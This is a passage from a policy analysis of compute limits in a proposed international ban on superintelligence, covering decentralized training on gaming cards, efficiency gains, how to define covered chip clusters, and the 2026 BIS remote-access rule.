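A ban on superintelligence would depend on a different claim, that home computers could never reach a fixed level of training compute such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Aarne and Petrie did not make that claim, and the evidence since then suggests that a well-organized group could reach that level. If nobody may train above 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest lawful training run would use about 39 times as much compute as the Pluralis run. Scattered cards could therefore become competitive with lawful training while remaining far below today's frontier.

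### Further training of existing models

Modifying a released model takes much less computation than training one. Covenant AI turned its 72-billion-parameter model into a chatbot by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code and mathematics. This took about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over 1 percent of the original run. MIRI's draft wouldn't require a developer to report a run of that size. A network as fast as Pluralis's could complete it in about eight days.

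Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines even better. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in a run called INTELLECT-2. Most machines only generated trial answers, while others used the scored answers to adjust the model. Generating answers took four times as much computing power as adjusting the model. The machines generating answers could use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they didn't have to wait for each new version.

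Suppose 1,000 people with RTX 5090s joined a similar project. A 32-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes. Each card can read that much memory about 110 times per second, so it produces roughly 100 tokens per second when writing one answer at a time. In a day, the 1,000 cards would write about 8.6 billion tokens. Each owner would upload about 35 megabytes of text, which takes five seconds on a typical home connection. Downloading a new version of the model would take about 20 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

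The links clearly do not limit the cards here, and the cards could write several times as much by working on many answers at once. Even at the slower rate, writing alone would reach 10²³ FLOP, MIRI's limit for further training, in about half a year. Owners of uncovered cards could break this limit more easily than the draft's other prohibition. What they would gain is less clear, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics and coding.

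### Running models at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent in July 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024. The true lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests.

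As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes no newer estimate for consumer cards. If the lag has stayed the same, one card can now run models about as good as the best released between December 2025 and June 2026.

Larger open-weight models, which anyone can download but which don't fit on one card, are closer to the frontier. Estimates of the gap from 2026 vary with the test:

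- **General ability, December.** According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.
- **General ability, May.** Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January.
- **Length of tasks, September.** Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on how long the tasks are that models can complete.
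- **Cybersecurity, October.** Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months.

Kimi's gap had been only 64 days when the model came out on November 4, and the gap grew by a day each day because no better open model replaced Kimi. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they take up 550 gigabytes, so an owner would need at least 18 RTX 5090s to hold them. That many cards would be a large expense for a household but not for a company, and they are far fewer than would make a covered cluster.

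People can do serious harm with open models. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. But running a model doesn't make it more capable, and open models stay close to the frontier only because companies keep releasing new ones. Under a ban, home users would be limited to the best model released beforehand, plus whatever improvements they could make with further training or better software.

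### How a fixed stock gains capacity

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. They select better training text, design models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and improve the rules for adjusting the parameters during training.

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), whose work Scher and colleagues also use. They studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the same chips become about 2.8 times as effective each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The central estimate is close to the threefold rate in Scher and colleagues' paper. The rate may have changed since 2023.

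The effect on a fixed stock of chips is simple compounding:

effective capacity after *t* years = today's capacity × (yearly gain)ᵗ

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years until a repeat of the Pluralis run matches 10²⁴ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 19 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 243 | 3.3 |
| 5.3 | 5.3 | 149 | about 4,200 | 2.2 |

The last column assumes that the same machines repeat the same 40-day run with the newest methods. At a threefold gain each year, in a little over three years the run would produce a model equal to one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft treaty would not prohibit that run, because it would still take only 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

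These gains do not reach every developer automatically. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Covenant-72B reached roughly the same test scores with 57 percent as much compute. If efficiency had tripled each year, it would have needed only about 5 percent. Training over the internet probably reduced Covenant's quality somewhat, and its developers used a fairly conventional design, but the comparison shows how far a small team can fall behind the trend.

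Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Part of that drop came from competition and better chips, so it overstates the gain from better methods alone on cards people already own.

### Do large developers benefit more?

Aarne and Petrie expect developers with the most computing power to stay ahead because better methods usually make large training runs more efficient too. If better methods triple efficiency for everyone, a company with 1,000 times a hobbyist's computing power still has 1,000 times the hobbyist's effective capacity.

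Under a ban, large developers can't use their computing capacity to train stronger models, so their advantage stops growing while the capacity of uncovered chips keeps rising. A company that obeys the treaty might own a million times as many chips as a violator and still have to stop training at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some of the advantage would remain. Governments and companies would keep the frontier models they had trained before the ban, and could run them on far more chips than any violator has. If frontier runs in mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a repeated Pluralis run would need about ten and a half years of threefold annual gains to match them. It would take almost 20 years at the slowest rate in the table and about seven at the fastest. These figures extrapolate a historical trend a long way, but they suggest that defenders would have a lead of years. A ten-year lead would still be shorter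 than the ban Scher and colleagues want, which could last for decades if necessary.

### Limits on research

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to stop the yearly gain as well as control the chips. Its eighth and ninth articles prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, people and organizations in member countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip such research anywhere in the world. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in selected organizations. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and pay for former AI developers to move into safer fields.

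If these rules worked perfectly, the yearly gain would fall to a factor of 1, and a fixed stock of uncovered chips would stay as capable as it is now. If they worked only partly and cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.2, the stock would become 2.5 times as effective after five years, instead of 243 times. The technical governance team expects that a rogue state with little computing power would need many years of research to offset the other countries' advantage in chips.

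The technical body could also use its emergency powers to lower the limits on training. The change would take effect immediately and last 30 days unless the treaty's council objected. Lower limits would help with runs that inspectors can see, but would do less about runs on scattered cards, whose owners might not report them under either limit.

Research is harder to monitor than chips because useful experiments can be small. The 800-million-parameter models in the experiment with long texts each took about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the amount a developer would have to report. Avraham and colleagues used models of about 1 billion parameters to test how well their system coped with unreliable machines. Inspectors who looked only for large runs would miss both projects, so the treaty has to rely on interviews, auditors and informants.

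A ban also can't withdraw methods that are already public. Pluralis has released the code for its system, and Covenant AI has released its model. People could keep using both on the cards they own, and open models can help them write and test new training software. The research limits would therefore preserve whatever margin exists when they take effect, and that margin shrinks each year governments wait.

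## Can a rule count clusters instead of chips?

A single gaming card or Mac is far too slow to break the training limits in MIRI's draft treaty. A ban could therefore exempt single processors and control only groups whose combined computing power exceeds a set total. MIRI's draft does this with its "covered chip cluster", and in November 2026 BIS adopted a rule that also adds up the scores of many chips. Drafters still have to decide which chips count, and inspectors have to notice when separate chips become a group.

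### What makes a group a cluster

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II* defines a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would add up the TPP of every chip and compare the sum with 253,440, which is 16 times the H100's score. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are at the same site.
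- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are networked to work on a task together.

The article's examples include three servers with eight H100s each in one building. Two such servers have exactly 16 H100s, so their owner would stay just within the limit. Another example is the GB200 NVL72, a single Nvidia cabinet with 72 processors.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. But the threshold applies to the total bandwidth of all the machines, so 26 office PCs with ordinary one-gigabit ports would exceed it if each machine's port counts once.

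Read literally, "any set of AI chips" would include 17 H100s in 17 different cities, because the phrase has no condition about location. That reading would make the three conditions pointless, so the authors probably did not intend it. The definition also leaves open how large a site is and whether the chips must have the same owner.

### Why the limit is 16

The main reason is the time a violator would need. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which a developer must report a run, and two years to perform the prohibited 10²⁴. They assume the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed.

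The arithmetic is correct. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 16 of them at half speed perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second. At that speed, 10²² operations take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ take a hundred times as long.

The time needed depends heavily on the number format, however. The same chips would take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, while newer chips with the same total TPP would take only one year with 4-bit numbers. Developers have begun to train models partly in 4-bit formats, so the two-year estimate may already be too long.

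Scher and colleagues also wanted to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that much computing power.

Their last reason is that small groups of chips are hard to find. They think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and could probably find 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, or perhaps 22 with cooling and other equipment, roughly as much as two or three home electric car chargers. Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but adds that a run lasting 730 days would be unprecedented and might be detected.

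This difficulty weakens the two-year figure, because a violator who can hide 16 H100s can probably hide more. On the same assumptions, 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, and 1,000 would reach it in 12 days. To find clusters in this range, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians who build data centers, and whistleblowers.

The draft sets a 120-day deadline for registering clusters. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests stages as an alternative: sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could then develop their methods as they went, but owners of small clusters would have more time to hide them.

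### Eight, 16 or 64?

The draft treaty and the book suggest different limits. A footnote to the website's definitions says that 16 is twice the limit the book presents as clearly safe, so the book's limit is eight of the best chips of 2024. The footnote calls 16 "likely still safe for some time yet" and leaves later changes to the treaty's technical body. Scher and colleagues also mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit, which the head of the technical body could impose under the draft's emergency powers.

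A critic on an online forum thought 16 was too low and proposed about 64. The largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the critic pointed out that 16 H100s using 16-bit numbers would need 1,981 years to match one. Since such runs had not caused a catastrophe, the critic argued, a treaty could allow enough chips to match one in about 50 years. That would take 64 H100s if better methods made training ten times as efficient.

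A co-author of the draft replied that the calculation should use 8-bit numbers, which would cut the 50 years to 25, and, more importantly, that the two sides were trying to prevent different things. The critic wanted to keep people from matching the frontier models of the day, while the draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times less than those models used. Another reader objected that methods had improved by far more than a factor of ten over the previous 50 years. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume for research without restrictions, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years.

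The table applies the draft's assumptions to all three limits. Costs are based on the 2025 price of 16 H100s.

| Limit (H100s) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years | $250,000 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2.4 months | 2 years | $500,000 |
| 64 | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months | $2 million |

If 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit for training, then 64 H100s is clearly too many. But 16 is hard to defend as a safe number for a ban that could last for decades, since a patient violator would have time for a two-year run. Applying the critic's 50-year standard to the draft's training limit would limit everyone to 0.64 of an H100, which is less than two RTX 4090s. A limit that low would defeat the purpose of counting clusters.

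The middle column shows that a lawful group of 16 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP, the draft's limit for further training of older models, in 73 days. The explanation given for the cluster limit omits this. The cluster limit therefore makes it slow to train a new model illegally but does little to stop someone from heavily modifying an existing one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute defends its low training limits by arguing that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, which it compares to driving toward a cliff in fog. It also expects any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will be more capable. If research continued at the same pace, a safe cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and 0.6 of an H100 after three.

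Another forum commenter suggested that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in under two hours, and the commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing such a limit. If so little computation is enough, neither a cluster limit nor a chip threshold could prevent superintelligence.

### An American rule that adds up chips

BIS now uses a much higher total to control the rental of computing power. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover computing capacity provided over the internet. A Chinese company that could not import restricted chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

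Since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This threshold equals about 758 H100s, or 47 times MIRI's limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. Its text uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because a presidential order replaced one term with the other, but the rule is unrelated to a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense.

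BIS adds up access across linked data centers as well as within a single one. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. On the day the rule took effect, the firm advised companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

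The two limits differ so much partly because MIRI's draft counts the chips in a group, whoever owns or uses them, while BIS counts only the computing power that certain foreign companies can use. A data center with 100,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to those companies without reaching the BIS threshold.

The aims also differ. BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models on American technology. On the draft's assumptions, 758 H100s would need about 21 years to match the estimated computation behind xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, but only 15 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The American threshold may be low enough to keep a customer from training a frontier model, but it would be too high to enforce MIRI's draft.

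BIS also has an easier job than treaty inspectors would. A data center that rents out its chips has contracts and payment records, and BIS makes the companies in the supply chain check who the customers are, so nobody has to search for hidden machines. Treaty inspectors would have to search, because someone who builds a secret cluster for their own use has no customers to check.

BIS had already added up TPP across chips in its abandoned worldwide licensing system of January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a quota of 790 million TPP for many countries, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. According to an article on JD Supra, one license exception in the same system required exporters to notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 202 H100s) or more. A treaty's drafters can't use either figure to determine how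 large a safe cluster is, because BIS chose one for whole countries and the other for single shipments.

### A gaming cafe and a computer room

A gaming cafe with 48 PCs, each with an RTX 4090, has a total TPP of 253,680, which is 240 points, or 0.1 percent, above MIRI's limit. If gaming cards count as AI chips, the cafe is a covered cluster, though it would not be with 47 cards. The PCs are counted together because they share a site, even if they never work on anything together.

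The cafe's owner would have to register the cards, and the government would have to update the register every 90 days. Before selling a card, the owner would need approval from the technical body, which requires 14 days' notice. A broken card would still count until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. The draft forbids governments to let chips be dispersed to get below the limit, so the owner could not sell a card for that purpose.

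For small groups of chips, Scher and colleagues suggest moving the hardware to a larger data center and giving the owner remote access. They don't think this is very burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. A gaming cafe could also stream games from a data center, but its customers pay for fast local machines, and the delay would spoil some games.

The cafe is less dangerous than its score suggests. If both sets of chips ran at half their speed for 16-bit training with 32-bit totals, the 48 cards would need about eight years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 16 H100s would need four. The cafe's network would slow the cards further. But an owner could rent out the machines every night for smaller jobs, and an inspector who saw 48 idle PCs in the afternoon could not tell what they had run the night before.

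A university computer room with 41 Macs, each with Apple's M6 chip and 32 gigabytes of memory, would have a total graphics TPP of about 14,000, less than one H100. It would take 735 of these Macs to exceed the limit on computing power. But the 41 Macs have 1,312 gigabytes of memory in total, just above the current draft's limit of 1,280. If Macs count as AI chips and their shared memory counts as accelerator memory, the room is a covered cluster, even though it would need about 36 years at half speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

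Large numbers of weak chips cause a similar problem for a limit on computing power. On the rough averages used earlier for the world's hardware, 267 gaming cards or 2,535 phones exceed 16 H100-equivalents. A large student residence could have that many gaming cards, all belonging to different people. The phones in a football stadium on match day would exceed the limit many times over, because the draft counts the NPUs in them as AI chips.

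Scher and colleagues would count any chips that people could configure to train or run AI, which would also cover recent server CPUs. Forty-two ordinary two-processor servers with Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ chips have a combined TPP of about 255,000 at the chips' boosted speed, so many banks and hospitals would have to declare their server rooms.

A cluster rule therefore needs its own definition of which chips count. A minimum TPP of 1,000 per chip would exclude phones and M6 Macs, along with their memory, but keep the RTX 4090 and the Xeon. The student residence would need a different fix, such as counting chips together only if one person or organization controls them or they work on a shared task. BIS's rule has a built-in minimum, because it counts only chips that its export rules already cover. A data center with 7,000 V100s has a total TPP of 14 million, but none of those chips count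 toward the threshold.

### Chips outside any cluster

The draft lets people keep smaller groups of AI chips outside declared facilities, as long as they don't combine them into a covered cluster, move them between sites to avoid monitoring or use them for prohibited training. Governments must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when new clusters form. The commentary applies this duty to chip sales above one H100-equivalent.

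It is unclear whether that figure refers to each chip or to each sale. If it refers to each chip, no current gaming card reaches it, and someone could buy 48 RTX 4090s at once without monitoring. If it refers to each sale, a purchase of three RTX 4090s is just above the limit, with a total TPP of 15,855. A buyer could still get 48 cards by making 24 purchases of two each, and dealers would have to share their records to detect this.

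Scher and colleagues considered requiring governments to register every such chip and sale. They decided against it because they expect few loose chips of this size to remain unaccounted for after governments catalog all the clusters, and because whistleblowers could report new ones. This is plausible for H100s, which companies mostly buy in servers of eight, but much less so for gaming cards, if they count. The world's gaming and workstation cards with a TPP above 4,800 could make up more than 90,000 groups at the limit, and most of these cards are in ordinary PCs.

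Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose small clusters. A secret data center needs builders, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it. But 48 graphics cards weigh about 100 kilograms, so one person could move them by car and install them without telling anyone.

### What is gained and what is lost

A cluster rule would affect far fewer owners than a threshold for single chips, which would affect millions or tens of millions, depending on its level. Probably tens of thousands of organizations own clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, though nobody has counted them. With a sensible minimum score, the cluster rule would still cover most of the world's data-center computing power.

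Counting clusters also removes much of the reward for designing a chip just below a threshold. A single-chip rule with a threshold of 4,800 TPP exempts a chip with a TPP of 4,799, but in a cluster that chip counts for almost exactly as much as one with 4,800. Nvidia's H20 was slow enough to escape the US thresholds of 2023, but 108 H20s would exceed MIRI's limit. Because someone with one or two chips has no duties under a cluster rule, drafters can also set the minimum score for counting a chip much lower than a threshold for owning one.

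The main drawback of counting clusters is that owners can assemble one after an inspection. A chip's speed is set at the factory, where an inspector can test it before it ships, but owners can connect more chips at any time, so inspectors have to keep checking. Owners also have a reason to split their chips among sites that each stay below the limit. Ten sites with 15 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 weeks if the links between them were fast enough. The draft would treat the ten sites as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were working together.

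Exporters and data centers face a similar problem under the BIS rule, which the bureau addresses by applying the license requirement to later changes of use. A data center that starts renting more computing power to Chinese companies than the threshold allows needs a license at that point, even if it took no part in the original export. A treaty could likewise require anyone who assembles a cluster of chips to register it before switching it on. Honest companies would probably comply, and a violator who was caught could not use the chips' lawful purchase as a defense. But to find unregistered clusters, officials would still need to know where large numbers of loose chips had gone.
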